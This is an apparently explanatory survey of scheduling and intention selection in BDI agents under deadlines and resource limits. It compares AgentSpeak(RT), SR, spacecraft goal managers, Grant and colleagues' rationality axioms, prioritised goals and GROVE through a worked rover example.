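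Dropping every job that overruns can be very wasteful. Suppose an agent has nine hours to do ten jobs, and each takes between zero and one hour, with every duration equally likely. At 90% confidence, the scheduler reserves 0.9 hours for each job, so all ten just fit. If the agent let every job run to the end, short jobs would make up for long ones, and the chance of taking more than nine hours would be one in 3,628,800. If it drops each job still unfinished after 0.9 hours, it has only a 35% chance of completing all ten. Under either policy, 90% confidence in each job's estimate doesn't mean a 90% chance of finishing the whole queue on time.

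Vikhorev and colleagues mention a milder rule, under which the agent instead reduces an overrunning job's priority to zero. The agent can then continue the job if it has time left after scheduling everything else. They say their guarantees still hold under this rule in some circumstances, but they left the rule out because it would complicate the proofs.

Small changes in the confidence level can also determine whether the agent accepts a job. In Vikhorev's power station, operators give an agent three tasks at 6:00, and a short circuit at the same moment adds a fourth:

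| Task | Priority | Minutes at 90% confidence | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the short circuit | 25 | 5 | 6:05 |
| Raise the water level | 10 | 5 | 6:55 |
| Raise the power level | 10 | 2 | 6:56 |
| Check all systems | 4 | 45 | 6:50 |

At a confidence level of 90%, the four tasks take 57 minutes, and the last deadline is 56 minutes away. The scheduler therefore drops the task with the lowest priority, a complete systems check of a nuclear power station. At 89%, the time curves for the four plans give a total of just under 55 minutes, and all four tasks meet their deadlines. The agent skips the check because of a difference of one percentage point in a confidence level that a developer could easily have set differently.

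The curves may also be wrong. Vikhorev points out that errors in estimating single actions add up over a plan. If a plan has ten actions, each estimated to take five minutes give or take half a minute, the estimate for the plan is fifty minutes give or take five. Plans that branch are harder to predict, and loops can make the error unacceptably large. An estimate that is too high makes the agent refuse work it could have done. If the estimate is too low, the agent may accept an intention that only looks feasible, which Vikhorev calls "false-feasible".

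All of this assumes that nothing new happens. When new events keep arriving, an intention also has to get onto the schedule and stay there. Vikhorev and colleagues estimate its overall chance of success as

E = F × (1 − U) × α

where F is the probability that the agent can schedule the intention when it arrives, and U is the probability that more important work later displaces it. They calculate F and U from how often events of each priority arrive, how long each takes and how far away its deadline is, assuming that events arrive at random at a known average rate. If F were 80% and U were 25%, an intention with a 90% time estimate would succeed only 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. A developer who finds this too low can reduce the number of important events or write faster plans for them. Raising α may not help, because the scheduler would then reserve more time for the important jobs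 and leave less for the others.

### One long job against many short ones

Suppose an agent has nine one-hour jobs, all due at hour 9. Before it starts, a nine-hour job arrives with a slightly higher priority and the same deadline. Under strict priority, the scheduler keeps the new job and drops the other nine. The schedule is still priority-maximal, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much lower-priority work an agent can lose.

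The nine-hour job causes this loss only because its deadline is tight. If it were due at hour 18, the agent would finish the nine short jobs by hour 9 and then do the long one. The loss depends on the job's *slack*, the time until its deadline minus the time it needs. A developer who wants an agent to get through more small jobs can give it earlier notice of the important jobs, or set later deadlines for them, without changing any priorities.

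AgentSpeak(RT) can also lose small jobs unnecessarily, because it drops intentions instead of suspending them. In the example with jobs A, B and C, if A takes two hours instead of four, the agent finishes both A and B by hour 5. That leaves exactly the three hours C needs before hour 8, but the agent has already dropped C.

It also chooses one plan for each event before it tests feasibility. If the nine-hour job had a second plan that took five hours and gave a slightly worse result, the agent could use that plan and still do four of the short jobs. But if the scheduler had already chosen the nine-hour plan, it would never test the five-hour one.

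Horling, Lesser and colleagues describe a more flexible system in *The Soft Real-Time Agent Control Architecture*. A planning component compares several ways of achieving a goal by their expected quality, cost and duration, and selects one that suits the current deadlines and resources. The system can therefore adjust both which goals it pursues and how well it achieves them. It also allows for work that keeps some value after the deadline.

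Horling and colleagues developed it for a network of sensors that track moving objects. To determine an object's position, three or more sensors have to measure its distance at nearly the same moment, within about one second if the object moves at one foot per second. A late measurement makes the position less accurate or unusable, but isn't disastrous. Horling and colleagues gave up formal guarantees in return for this flexibility. They expect the system to be fast enough on average, which seems reasonable for tracking but not for responding to a short circuit in a power station.

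### Interleaving the steps of several plans

So far, each job has taken a fixed time whatever else the agent does. But an agent can sometimes save time by mixing the steps of its plans, which is called *interleaving*. For example, a robot at cell 1 of a row of numbered cells might have to carry one block from cell 10 to cell 20 and another from cell 11 to cell 21. If it finishes the first delivery before starting the second, it moves 9 + 10 + 9 + 10 = 38 cells. If it picks up both blocks on the way and then delivers both, it moves only 20.

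A scheduler that treats each plan as a single block of time can't find this saving. Interleaving is also risky, because a step of one plan can undo something another plan needs. A rover that has driven to a ridge for one job can't drive away for a second job until it has finished the first.

Yao, Logan and Thangarajah present a scheduler that searches for good interleavings in *Intention Selection with Deadlines*. They call it SR. It represents each goal as a tree that contains the possible plans for the goal, the actions and subgoals in each plan, and the possible plans for those subgoals. Whenever the agent has to decide what to do next, SR builds a second tree, of possible sequences of steps from all the agent's plans. It repeats four operations:

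1. Select a promising sequence that it has already partly explored.
2. Extend the sequence by each step that the agent could take next.
3. Simulate the rest at random, until the agent has achieved all its goals or can't take any further step.
4. Record how many goals the simulation achieved and how late they were, and use the result to guide the next round.

After a set number of rounds, the agent takes the step that led to the best results. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search. SR ranks results first by how many goals the agent achieves before their deadlines. If two results tie, it ranks the one with less *tardiness* higher. Tardiness is how far past a preferred completion time, set earlier than the deadline, the agent finishes.

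Yao and colleagues compared SR with AgentSpeak(RT) in a simulation much like the example above. A robot moved along a line of 30 cells, 20 of which contained a block. For each goal, it had to collect two particular blocks and stack them in a particular cell, and it could carry any number of blocks at once. Picking up a block, stacking it, or moving one cell took 100 units of time. The robot started with three goals and received another every 1,650 units. An average goal took 3,300 units to achieve, so the robot usually had to work on more than one at a time to keep up. The table gives the average results for 50 sets of ten goals.

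| Time allowed for each goal | Goals achieved, SR | Goals achieved, AgentSpeak(RT) | Tardiness, SR | Tardiness, AgentSpeak(RT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 10 | 6.96 | 0 | 2,386 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.38 | 2,340 | 3,195 |
| 7,500 | 9.34 | 5.04 | 3,874 | 3,220 |

With the tightest deadline, SR achieved almost twice as many goals as AgentSpeak(RT). Its tardiness was also higher, but this figure must be a total over several goals, because a goal counted only if it was achieved by its deadline, which was 2,500 units after the preferred time. Per goal achieved, SR's tardiness was about 415 units, compared with about 640 for AgentSpeak(RT).

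The experiment shows how much an agent can gain from interleaving when its jobs overlap, but the design favours SR because a robot that can carry any number of blocks along a line has many chances to combine trips. Yao and colleagues also scored only the number of goals and their tardiness, and didn't give the goals different priorities, so the test didn't measure what AgentSpeak(RT) does best. SR as they describe it has no rule for giving up several minor goals to save a major one. Its simulations also leave out changes that the agent doesn't cause, and a limited number of random simulations can miss the best sequence.

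Vikhorev's thesis includes a version of AgentSpeak(RT) that can carry out several intentions at once. It lets two intentions overlap only if they are unlikely enough to need the same resource. This helps an agent that can, for example, run a computer analysis while it drives. It wouldn't let the robot pick up both blocks on one trip, because both deliveries need its wheels.

### When a valid plan can't run

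An agent that makes new plans as well as scheduling them has a further problem, because its planner and scheduler may have different information. Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem when they built the three-layer system described in *Real-Time BDI Agents*. The top layer selects goals by priority and searches a library for a suitable plan. If there isn't one, it calls a planner to produce one that meets the goal's deadline, and adds the result to the library. The middle layer checks that the plan can run alongside those already in progress, then monitors its execution. The bottom layer runs the individual tasks on a processor, using a rule such as earliest deadline first.

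In one test, set in a video game where robots collect resources and bring them to a warehouse, the planner found an optimal plan for two robots that would achieve the goal in 600 units of time. The plan allowed each robot one action at a time, and every action met its deadline. But the program that controlled both robots ran on one processor with limited capacity, and the planner had no information about how much of that capacity each action would use. At the fourth step, the two robots' actions together needed more capacity than the processor had, so the plan couldn't run.

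The middle layer detected the problem, and the agent could then look for another plan. But unless the planner receives information about processor capacity, it may propose a second plan with the same fault. Traldi and colleagues intend to include the scheduler's limits in the planner's search. This would make the planner's problem harder, but the planner would not waste time on plans that the scheduler has to reject.

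Their system also guarantees less about timing than its name suggests. It ignores the time its planner and reasoning cycle take, and it reacts to outside events only after completing the tasks it has already scheduled. In one run, a player added a second robot at time 15, but the agent didn't notice until time 20, when the first robot finished its current move. The five-unit delay made little difference in that game, but with longer tasks the delay could be serious. AgentSpeak(RT) has a proven limit on its response time, but it can't create a plan that its programmers didn't foresee.

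### Schedulers on spacecraft

Spacecraft have limited processors and may be out of contact with their operators for long periods, so even a simple scheduler can be useful on one if it is fast and predictable. Rabideau, Chien and McLaren (2008) designed such a scheduler, the Goal Manager, which they describe in *Tractable Goal Selection with Oversubscribed Resources*. They required each goal to have a fixed start time and duration, so the Goal Manager only has to decide which goals to accept, not when to carry them out. This suits a satellite, which can observe a particular place only when its orbit passes over it.

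The Goal Manager accepts goals in order of priority, as AgentSpeak(RT) does, and breaks ties in favour of the goal requested first. Suppose that the middle one of three consecutive observations overlaps both of the others, and that the last has the highest priority and the first has the lowest. The Goal Manager accepts the last observation, rejects the middle one because of the overlap, and then accepts the first, because the middle one, which would have blocked it, is no longer in the schedule.

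It differs from AgentSpeak(RT) in two ways. Once a goal has started, it stays in the schedule even if a more important one arrives, so the spacecraft doesn't abandon half-finished work. The Goal Manager also stores rejected goals until their time has passed. An earlier paper, *Runtime Goal Selection with Oversubscribed Resources* (Rabideau and Chien, 2008), explains why this is useful. A Mars orbiter might be unable to relay low-priority data from a rover because it has a more important observation to make at the same time. If a fault makes that observation impossible, the Goal Manager can select the stored relay goal without new instructions from Earth. If the rover has a fault and urgently needs to send data, it can raise the relay's priority so that the relay displaces the observation.

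The main model for this work was Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite whose software could already change its own goals. The software could examine images on board and, if it detected an eruption, raise the priority of further images of that volcano. The satellite's instruments could point at only one target at a time, so requests for images of neighbouring places often conflicted. Rabideau and colleagues report that the satellite's scientists were most comfortable with a strict order of priority, and that spacecraft engineers tend to prefer consistent, predictable methods to more powerful ones.

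In tests on 300 sets of 300 goals based on the satellite and another 300 sets with randomly generated goals and resources, the Goal Manager's results were as good as or slightly worse than those of a search through every way of breaking ties. They were much better than those of a simple method that accepts goals in order of start time and ignores later requests. In the random problems, the time it took to add a goal grew roughly in proportion to the number of goals, but in the satellite problems, where almost every goal needed the same file system, it grew with the square of that number.

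"Near optimal" here means close to the best score under a rule that gave each goal more weight than any number of less important goals combined. That rule builds in the assumption that strict priority is the right standard. The tests show that first come, first served is a good way to break ties, but not that scientists would have preferred the goals the program chose. The Goal Manager was a prototype tested in a simulator, although NASA missions had flown the command system it extends.

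The Perseverance rover's scheduling software, by contrast, has run thousands of activities on Mars. It gives each activity the first slot that works, so it can produce different schedules from an earliest-deadline-first scheduler. With jobs A, B and C from the first example, a scheduler that followed only the first-slot rule would give A hours 0 to 4. B, which is due at hour 4, would no longer fit, so the scheduler would reject it and run C from hour 4 to hour 7. Starting A three hours later would have allowed it to complete A and the more important B instead.

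## Three formal definitions of a rational agent

Two schedulers with different rules can choose different jobs from the same agenda. Judging which choice is rational requires a definition of a good result that does not depend on how the agent reaches it. Researchers who study BDI agents have proposed several such definitions, which differ in whether the agent should rank sets of intentions, single goals, or complete courses of action.

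### Five axioms

Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, describe an agent's state of mind by five components:

- B, the agent's beliefs
- D, its desires
- I, its intentions
- v, a function that gives each set of desires a value of zero or more
- c, a function that gives sets of actions a cost of zero or more

An intention is a pair ⟨α, θ⟩, where α is an action and θ is the goal the agent expects α to achieve. The action can be complex, so α can stand for a whole plan. One of the rover's intentions would be ⟨do job 1, job 1 is finished⟩.

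The *benefit* of a set of intentions is the value of the goals minus the cost of the actions:

ben(I) = v(goals of I) − c(actions of I)

This is the same quantity as net benefit in planning. A rational agent satisfies five axioms:

- **A1.** Its beliefs are consistent.
- **A2.** For each intention ⟨α, θ⟩, it believes that it can carry out α and that doing so will achieve θ.
- **A3.** The goals of its intentions are logically consistent with each other.
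- **A4.** It doesn't already believe that any of these goals is true.
- **A5.** No other set of intentions that satisfies the first four axioms has a greater benefit.

An agent that satisfies A1 to A4 is *weakly rational*. Its intentions make sense, but there may be better ones. An agent that also satisfies A5 is *rational*.

Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a man in Paris who wants to visit a colleague in London, stop being hungry and have a good meal. He can take a taxi to the airport, eat well there and fly. This satisfies all three desires, which are worth 1,100 together, and costs 590, so the benefit is 510. He can instead take the bus, eat a takeaway on the way and fly. This costs 540, but he misses the good meal, so the desires he satisfies are worth 1,035 and the benefit is 495. Both sets of intentions are weakly rational, but only the first is rational.

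Then the colleague invites him to dinner at a fine restaurant. The trip to London now guarantees a good meal, so the bus and the takeaway also satisfy all three desires, and their benefit rises to 1,100 − 540 = 560. His desires have not changed, but A5 now requires him to give up the taxi and the airport restaurant.

### Can a rational rover intend all four jobs?

Weak rationality allows the rover to intend all four jobs at once. The rover's beliefs are consistent. A2 applies to each intention separately, and with a full battery the rover can do any one of the jobs. The four goals don't contradict each other as statements, and none of the jobs is finished yet. To keep their theory simple, Grant and colleagues assume that carrying out one intention never affects whether the agent can carry out another. That assumption fails for the rover, since job 1 uses battery that job 2 needs.

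A5 can make matters worse. If the jobs have weights of 10, 8, 6 and 3, and one point is subtracted for each hour of battery used, doing all four has the greatest benefit, as it did in net-benefit planning. The axioms then *require* the rover to intend all four jobs, even though its battery will run out partway through.

The operators can prevent this through the cost function. The man in Paris can't take both the taxi and the bus, so Grant and colleagues give that pair an infinite cost. Their definition allows only finite costs, but any cost greater than the total value of the desires has the same effect. Suppose every set of jobs that takes more than ten hours costs 28 points, one more than all four jobs are worth, and every other set costs nothing. With the weights above, the rational choice is then G2, G3 and G4. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, it is G1 and G3. So the axioms give the rover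 a sensible answer only because the operators have put the battery limit into the costs, and A1 to A4 play no part in it.

Costs are assigned to sets of actions, so they can also represent savings from combining actions. In Paris, the taxi and the airport meal cost 50 each but 90 together. The operators could lower the combined cost of jobs 1 and 2 in the same way if the two shared a drive. But the planner has to work out the cost of each combination beforehand.

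One of the earlier variations doesn't fit the definition from Grant and colleagues, which requires that adding an action never lower the cost of a set. In that variation, job 1 takes twelve hours, and the rover can do it only if it also cleans its solar panels. Job 1 alone would have to cost at least 28 points to be ruled out. Job 1 with the cleaning would then cost at least as much, so it would be ruled out too, even though the rover can do both.

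Grant and colleagues prove that checking A5 is *co-NP-complete*, even when the agent can look up any value or cost quickly. Given a better set of intentions, the agent can quickly confirm that its own set isn't the best. But every known method that can always rule out a better set requires, in the worst case, a search that grows exponentially with the number of possible intentions. The proof turns a famous hard problem, whether any assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies a logical formula, into the question of whether an agent that intends nothing could do better.

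The theory also has no model of time, so it cannot represent deadlines or the order of the jobs. Van Zee (2020) treats intention as a commitment toward time. In that theory, the agent stays committed to its intended actions as long as its beliefs and intentions are coherent as a whole, so intentions are no longer tested one by one.

### Changing as little as possible

When an agent's beliefs, desires, values or costs change, several sets of intentions may tie for the greatest benefit. Grant and colleagues break such ties with a rule of minimal change. Among the best sets, the agent chooses one that keeps as many of its old intentions as possible. If several sets still tie, it chooses the smallest of them. Grant and colleagues argue that revising less takes less effort and makes the agent easier for others to predict.

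With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rover's two sets both score 6. If it already intends G1 and G3, it should keep them, because the other set, G2, G3 and G4, includes only one of its current intentions. But if the operators raise the weight of G4 from 1 to 1.1, the other set scores 6.1 and the rover has to switch. Minimal change only breaks ties, so it gives an agent no reason to keep its intentions when another set scores slightly higher.

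Grant and colleagues call an intention *strongly intended* if it belongs to all the best sets the agent could choose. In the tie above, the rover strongly intends only G3, the one goal that both sets contain. Checking whether an intention is strongly intended is at least as hard as checking A5.

Sometimes the change comes from outside, as when an owner tells the agent to adopt a particular intention. In the mildest version, the agent complies only if it loses no benefit. If the operators tell the rover to intend G4 while the two sets are tied, the rover can switch to G2, G3 and G4. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 it can't comply, because the best feasible set with G4 scores 9, while G1 with G3 scores 10. In stronger versions, the agent changes its beliefs, its costs, or its desires and their values until the new intention is rational. Grant and colleagues compare this to an employee who has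 to adjust to a company's new priorities.

The Little Nell problem reappears here. Suppose Dudley learns that he can save Nell, and believes that if he can save her, she will be saved. He would conclude that she will be saved, and A4 would then forbid him to intend it. Grant and colleagues have the agent delete the belief that links "I can" directly to "it will be so". They leave for later work the cases where a longer chain of beliefs leads to the same result.

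### Building chosen goals from a ranking

*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) replaces values and costs with a strict order of goals. It uses the *situation calculus*, a logic for describing how actions change the world. A *situation* is the result of a sequence of actions. A *path* is an infinite sequence of situations in which the agent gets from each situation to the next by an action that is executable in the earlier one.

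A goal is a condition on a whole path, so the theory treats achievement and maintenance goals in the same way. The achievement goal "eventually finish job 1" is true of every path on which job 1 is finished at some point, and the maintenance goal "always keep the battery above 10%" is true of every path on which the charge stays above that level.

Each *prioritised goal* has its own level, and prioritised goals may conflict or be impossible. The agent derives its *chosen goals*, which are its intentions, from them in order of priority. Let C₀ be the set of paths that start from a situation the agent might be in, given what it knows, and let Gₙ be the set of paths on which the goal at level n is true. Then

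Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∩ Gₙ if the two sets have any path in common, and Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ otherwise.

The agent starts with every path it considers possible and goes down its list of goals. For each goal, it keeps only the paths that also achieve that goal. If none do, it marks the goal as inactive and goes on to the next with the same paths.

For the rover, each job has enough battery as a precondition, so no path contains more than ten hours of work. On some paths, the rover finishes job 1, so G1 becomes active. None of these paths also includes job 2, so G2 stays inactive. Some of the paths with job 1 include job 3, so G3 becomes active. None of those also includes job 4, so G4 stays inactive. The rover's chosen goals are G1 and G3.

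This is the method of going down the list under strict priority, and it produces the only priority-maximal set. But here the agent tests each goal against complete paths, which removes two earlier difficulties. If jobs 1 and 2 share a drive, some paths include that drive only once, so the rover finds the set G1, G2 and G4 without anyone calculating the jobs' combined requirements. If the rover has to clean its solar panels to finish a twelve-hour job 1, it finds that G1 is achievable because some paths include cleaning them first.

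The chosen goals are consistent with each other and with the agent's knowledge, at least when the list is finite. The agent starts with at least one path and never takes a step that would leave it with none, so at the end there is still a path on which all the chosen goals are true. This shows only that the agent doesn't know success to be impossible. If the rover doesn't know whether the route to the ridge is open, it considers some situations possible in which the route is open, and those are enough to make G1 a chosen goal.

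Khan and Lespérance's agent maximises its utility, as they say it does, only if the weights are unequal enough to reproduce strict priority. Weights of 10, 8, 6 and 3 are too close together. The operators could get around this by making "jobs 2, 3 and 4 are all finished" the top goal, since a goal can be any condition on a path, but then they would have to compare the sets of jobs themselves.

### Optimizing and committed agents

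An agent of this kind keeps its inactive goals. After each action, it discards the paths that didn't begin with that action and works out its chosen goals again, so an inactive goal can become active later.

Khan and Lespérance give the example of an agent that wants, in order of priority, to always be rich, to get a PhD and to always be happy. It knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, so it chooses to be rich and happy, and the PhD goal stays inactive. If being rich became impossible, the PhD would be the agent's most important achievable goal, and the agent would give up being happy to get it.

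This is the "optimizing" agent. Khan's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Rational Agents*, also describes a "committed" agent, which keeps its current intentions even when it gets the chance to pursue a more important goal that conflicts with them. For example, a committed agent that could no longer be rich would stay happy and do without the PhD.

Suppose the rover has chosen G1 and G3 and starts with G1. After three hours, the instrument for G1 breaks, and seven hours of battery remain. An optimizing rover goes down its list again. It can do G2 in five hours, which leaves too little time for G3 but enough for G4. A committed rover keeps G3, which takes four hours and leaves three, enough for G4 but not for G2.

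| | Goals after the failure | Hours used of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing | G2, G4 | 6 |
| Committed | G3, G4 | 5 |

The optimizing rover does better by its own ranking. But it has to reconsider every choice whenever anything changes, and it would let down other agents that relied on it to do job 3.

Khan built a programming language, SR-APL, on the committed version. Leask reports that Khan and Lespérance proved three properties of agents written in it. The first is that the agent's knowledge is consistent with its chosen goals, including the plans it has adopted. The other two amount to a guarantee that every action the agent takes is consistent with its intentions, but they hold only if nothing but the agent's own actions changes the world. These results don't show that the agent's goals are the best available, and a committed agent's goals sometimes aren't.

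### GROVE: ranking complete courses of action

GROVE ("Goals Reified Over Valid Executions") ranks *executions*, the complete sequences of actions that an agent might carry out, rather than goals or sets of goals. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, by Leask, Alechina and Logan, introduced GROVE, and Leask developed it further in the 2021 thesis.

The agent has a library of plans, whose steps are actions and subgoals. In each cycle it updates its beliefs and goals and then does the following:

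1. For each goal, it generates every *trace*, a complete sequence of actions that achieves the goal, with one plan chosen for each subgoal.
2. It generates every interleaving of traces for every subset of its goals. The steps of each trace stay in order.
3. It discards every interleaving in which one step destroys a condition that a later step needs. It also discards those that it can't carry out from its present situation.
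4. It ranks the rest by preference.
5. It takes the first step of one of the most preferred.

If each of the rover's jobs is a single step, there are 65 interleavings: 1 with no jobs, 4 with one job, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four. The battery is enough for 21 of them. Under strict priority, the best are the two orders of G1 and G3. With weights of 10, 8, 6 and 3, the best are the six orders of G2, G3 and G4.

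The preference can also leave executions unranked. Suppose the operators can't decide between the two sets. All eight of these interleavings are then equally acceptable to the rover, since no other execution is preferred to any of them. In GROVE, an agent's intentions are the goals that it achieves in *every* most preferred execution, so the rover intends only G3. This matches Grant and colleagues' idea of a strongly intended goal. If the rover does job 1 first, it can no longer carry out the larger set, even though its preferences hadn't ruled that set out.

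Whether GROVE finds a shared drive depends on how the programmers wrote the plans. If "drive to the ridge" is a fixed step in the plans for both job 1 and job 2, the second drive is impossible, because the precondition for driving there is that the rover is at its base. But if the step is the subgoal "be on the ridge", the agent also generates a trace in which it skips that subgoal because something else has already achieved it. The rover can then drive once and do both jobs.

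Resources enter GROVE mainly through preconditions. Leask and colleagues mention time, energy and money as resources that can make two goals impossible to achieve together. But their conditions are either true or false, and each action has a fixed list of effects. So to represent a battery, a programmer would need a separate version of job 1 for each level of charge at which the rover might start it.

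### Keeping progress when plans change

An agent that always compares complete executions might start again from the beginning whenever its goals change. Leask discusses a cafeteria agent that has one order for coffee and one for tea, and has just picked up a cup. If the customer who wanted coffee cancels, the agent should use the cup for tea, not put it down and start again. If it has already poured the coffee, its actions so far no longer match the start of any execution that only makes tea.

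GROVE deals with this by keeping a history of the agent's actions. When the agent looks for a way to continue, it may drop from the history the steps that served a goal it has given up, and then consider executions that begin with the remaining steps. In the paper by Leask and colleagues, the agent must drop as few steps as possible. In the thesis, it compares only what is still to be done, so it may abandon more of its earlier work if that leads to a better continuation.

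Suppose the operators give jobs G1 to G4 weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the rover starts with G1. After three hours, they change the weights to 10, 8, 6 and 3. With these weights at the start of the day, the best choice would have been G2, G3 and G4. Now seven hours of battery remain, and G1 needs three more. Finishing G1 and doing G3 is worth 16, whereas the best alternative without G1, doing G2 and G4, is worth 11. The rover carries on with G1 because the work it has already done leaves less time needed to finish. In Grant and colleagues' theory, intentions have no stages, so the operators would have to enter new costs to get the same result.

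Leask proves that a GROVE agent satisfies A1 to A4, and that it also satisfies A5 if its preference ranks executions by benefit. When the world can change unexpectedly, A2 holds only in part. The agent always has an execution that would work from its present situation, but an unexpected change may stop the agent from completing it.

Leask also compares GROVE with the goal life cycle of Harland and colleagues. In a static world where actions never fail, an agent that follows the life cycle can do anything a GROVE agent does. It can also do things a GROVE agent would not, because it checks only whether it can take the next step of each plan. For example, it could begin a second plan after the first has destroyed something the second will need at a later step.

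If a plan fails halfway and the obstacle later disappears, a GROVE agent can resume where it stopped, because the completed steps are still in its history. An agent that has dropped the goal under the life cycle would have to adopt it again and start from the beginning.

### Sampling when there are too many executions

The rover can compare 65 interleavings easily, but the number grows very fast. Two ten-step plans have 184,756 interleavings, and three have more than five trillion. Leask therefore proposes a bounded version, in which the agent generates interleavings at random and follows the best one it finds.

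Let b be the number of steps that the agent can simulate in one cycle and l the average length of an interleaving. The agent can then generate about b/l interleavings. If each one has a probability p of being good enough, the probability that at least one is good enough is

1 − (1 − p)^(b/l)

The reasoning is that a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all b/l attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^(b/l).

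Suppose the rover follows strict priority and is equally likely to generate any of its 65 interleavings, which average about three steps. Two of them are best, so p is 2/65. With a bound of 30 steps, the rover can generate about ten interleavings and has a 27% chance of finding one of the best two. With 300 steps, the chance is 96%. If the rover used weights of 10, 8, 6 and 3 instead of strict priority, all six orders of G2, G3 and G4 would be best, and 30 steps would give it a 62% chance of finding one. Sampling is more likely to find a good set of goals when the agent can achieve the set in many orders.

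In larger problems, the agent can't count the good interleavings, so Leask estimates p as the product of two proportions. One is the proportion of interleavings that meet a chosen standard of preference, such as the top 5%. The other is the proportion that are *coherent*, meaning that no step spoils a later one. To estimate the second, Leask assumes that some steps are critical, that they are scattered at random, and that an interleaving fails if two critical steps are next to each other. With n ordinary and k critical steps, the proportion without such a clash is

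C(n + 1, k) / C(n + k, k)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The top line counts the ways to put the critical steps into different gaps between the ordinary ones, including the gaps at the two ends. The bottom line counts all the ways to place them.

The results are very sensitive to the number of conflicts. The table assumes interleavings of 15 steps, a standard of the top 5%, and enough computation for 100 attempts.

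| Critical steps | Coherent | p | Chance of finding a good interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3.1% | 96% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 0.2% | 19% |

Sampling therefore works best when the agent's plans seldom interfere with each other, but that is also when the agent least needs to compare ways of interleaving them.

The guarantee also requires that the plans be fixed, so that the agent can generate all the traces in advance, and that the attempts be independent. Leask assumes that preferences follow a normal distribution, with many average executions and few very good or very bad ones. If the standard is a percentile, the shape of the distribution does not affect p, but it does determine how much worse than the best an execution in the top 5% might be.

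The model of conflict suits ordering problems better than resource limits. If a rover has to stay on a ridge until it finishes a job, it can avoid driving away too early by doing things in a better order. Reordering doesn't help with the battery limit, because G1 and G2 take eleven hours in either order. An agent could avoid many useless attempts by first checking whether a set of goals fits within the limit.

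An agent that takes new samples in every cycle might also abandon a good execution for a worse one because it didn't happen to generate the good one again. To prevent this, Leask has the agent keep the best execution from the previous cycle and replace it only with a better one. The agent could also store several others in case circumstances change and it can no longer carry out its first choice. The thesis leaves implementing the bounded version to later work, so these probabilities come from the model, not from tests. The scheduler SR, which Yao and colleagues tested, also samples interleavings, but it uses earlier results to decide where to search next.

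### How the definitions compare

| | What the agent ranks | Where the battery limit enters | How the agent finds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five axioms | Sets of intentions, by value minus cost | The cost function | Worst-case exponential search, with all values and costs known |
| Prioritised goals | Single goals, in strict order | Preconditions, which limit the possible paths | Not specified: the definition refers to infinite paths |
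| GROVE | Complete executions, in any consistent order | Preconditions, and preference if it counts costs | Full search, or sampling with a known chance of success |

Leask's main criticism of Grant and colleagues is that their agent knows a plan's cost and result but not its steps, so it can't tell whether two plans will interfere with or help each other. It also can't replace half of a plan that has gone wrong, and the theory assumes that an action the agent believes it can carry out never fails. The rover confirms the main criticism, since weak rationality allows it to intend all four jobs. Grant and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and their axioms are still useful for testing more detailed models, as Leask does.

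Leask objects that Khan and Lespérance rank goals strictly and have no preferences between plans. If the rover could do job 1 by a safe route or a risky one, their ranking would not favour the safe route unless the operators added safety as a goal. Leask also objects that an agent adopts a plan as long as the plan doesn't make its existing goals impossible, without working out every subgoal in full. The second objection applies to the programming language, where the agent may have to repair its plans later, but it is weaker against the 2010 logic, where a goal has to be true of a complete path.

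GROVE covers only goals of achievement, whereas Khan and Lespérance's logic also handles conditions that the agent has to maintain. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan, 2024) examines how an agent can pursue several intentions at once when its goals are of this more general kind.

Leask criticises Harland and colleagues for not specifying how an agent decides which goals to pursue, but GROVE also leaves a large part of the definition open. The developer has to supply a preference between executions, and Leask doesn't explain how to derive one. If the operators can't say whether G1 is worth more than G2 and G4 together, they can't use GROVE to find out. This gap is smaller than the one Leask criticises, because the model determines everything else once the preference is known.

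The limit b in the bounded version is a second number that comes from outside the definition. Raising b from 300 to 450 steps would increase the rover's chance of finding the best set from 96% to 99%. Leask's formula gives this improvement but doesn't determine whether it is worth the battery power the extra computation would use.

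## The cost of thinking: when to plan, act or reconsider

Planning and scheduling use up the resources they are supposed to allocate. Suppose that an hour of thinking uses as much of the rover's battery as an hour of work, and that jobs 1 and 2 may share a two-hour drive, but the rover would have to think for an hour to find out. With weights of 10, 8, 6 and 3, the best set it can still achieve depends on how long it thinks and what it finds:

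| Hours of thinking | Hours left | Best set if it finds a shared drive | Value | Best set if it doesn't | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – | G2, G3, G4 | 17 |
| 1 | 9 | G1, G2 | 18 | G2, G3 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | G1, G4 | 13 | G1, G4 | 13 |

An hour of thinking gains one point if it reveals the shared drive and loses three if it reveals nothing. A second hour is wasted either way, because eight hours are too few for G1 and G2 even with a single drive.

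Waiting for evidence can cause the same problem. In *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, Schut and Wooldridge (2002) give the example of MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN couldn't decide sooner, whereas a doctor often has to start treatment on early evidence.

### Stopping at a plan that is good enough

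Herbert Simon proposed that an agent should stop looking once it has an option that is good enough. He called this *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe a satisficing agent as one that sets an "aspiration level" in advance and deliberates until it finds a solution that reaches it.

If the rover's aspiration level is 16 and the first feasible set it finds is G1 and G3, it accepts that set and starts work. It misses the set G2, G3 and G4, which would have scored one point more, but it doesn't use any battery looking for it or need to estimate its chance of finding something better. Simon thought people and animals get by this way, and he described a simulated organism that could survive in its environment with very simple means of perceiving and choosing.

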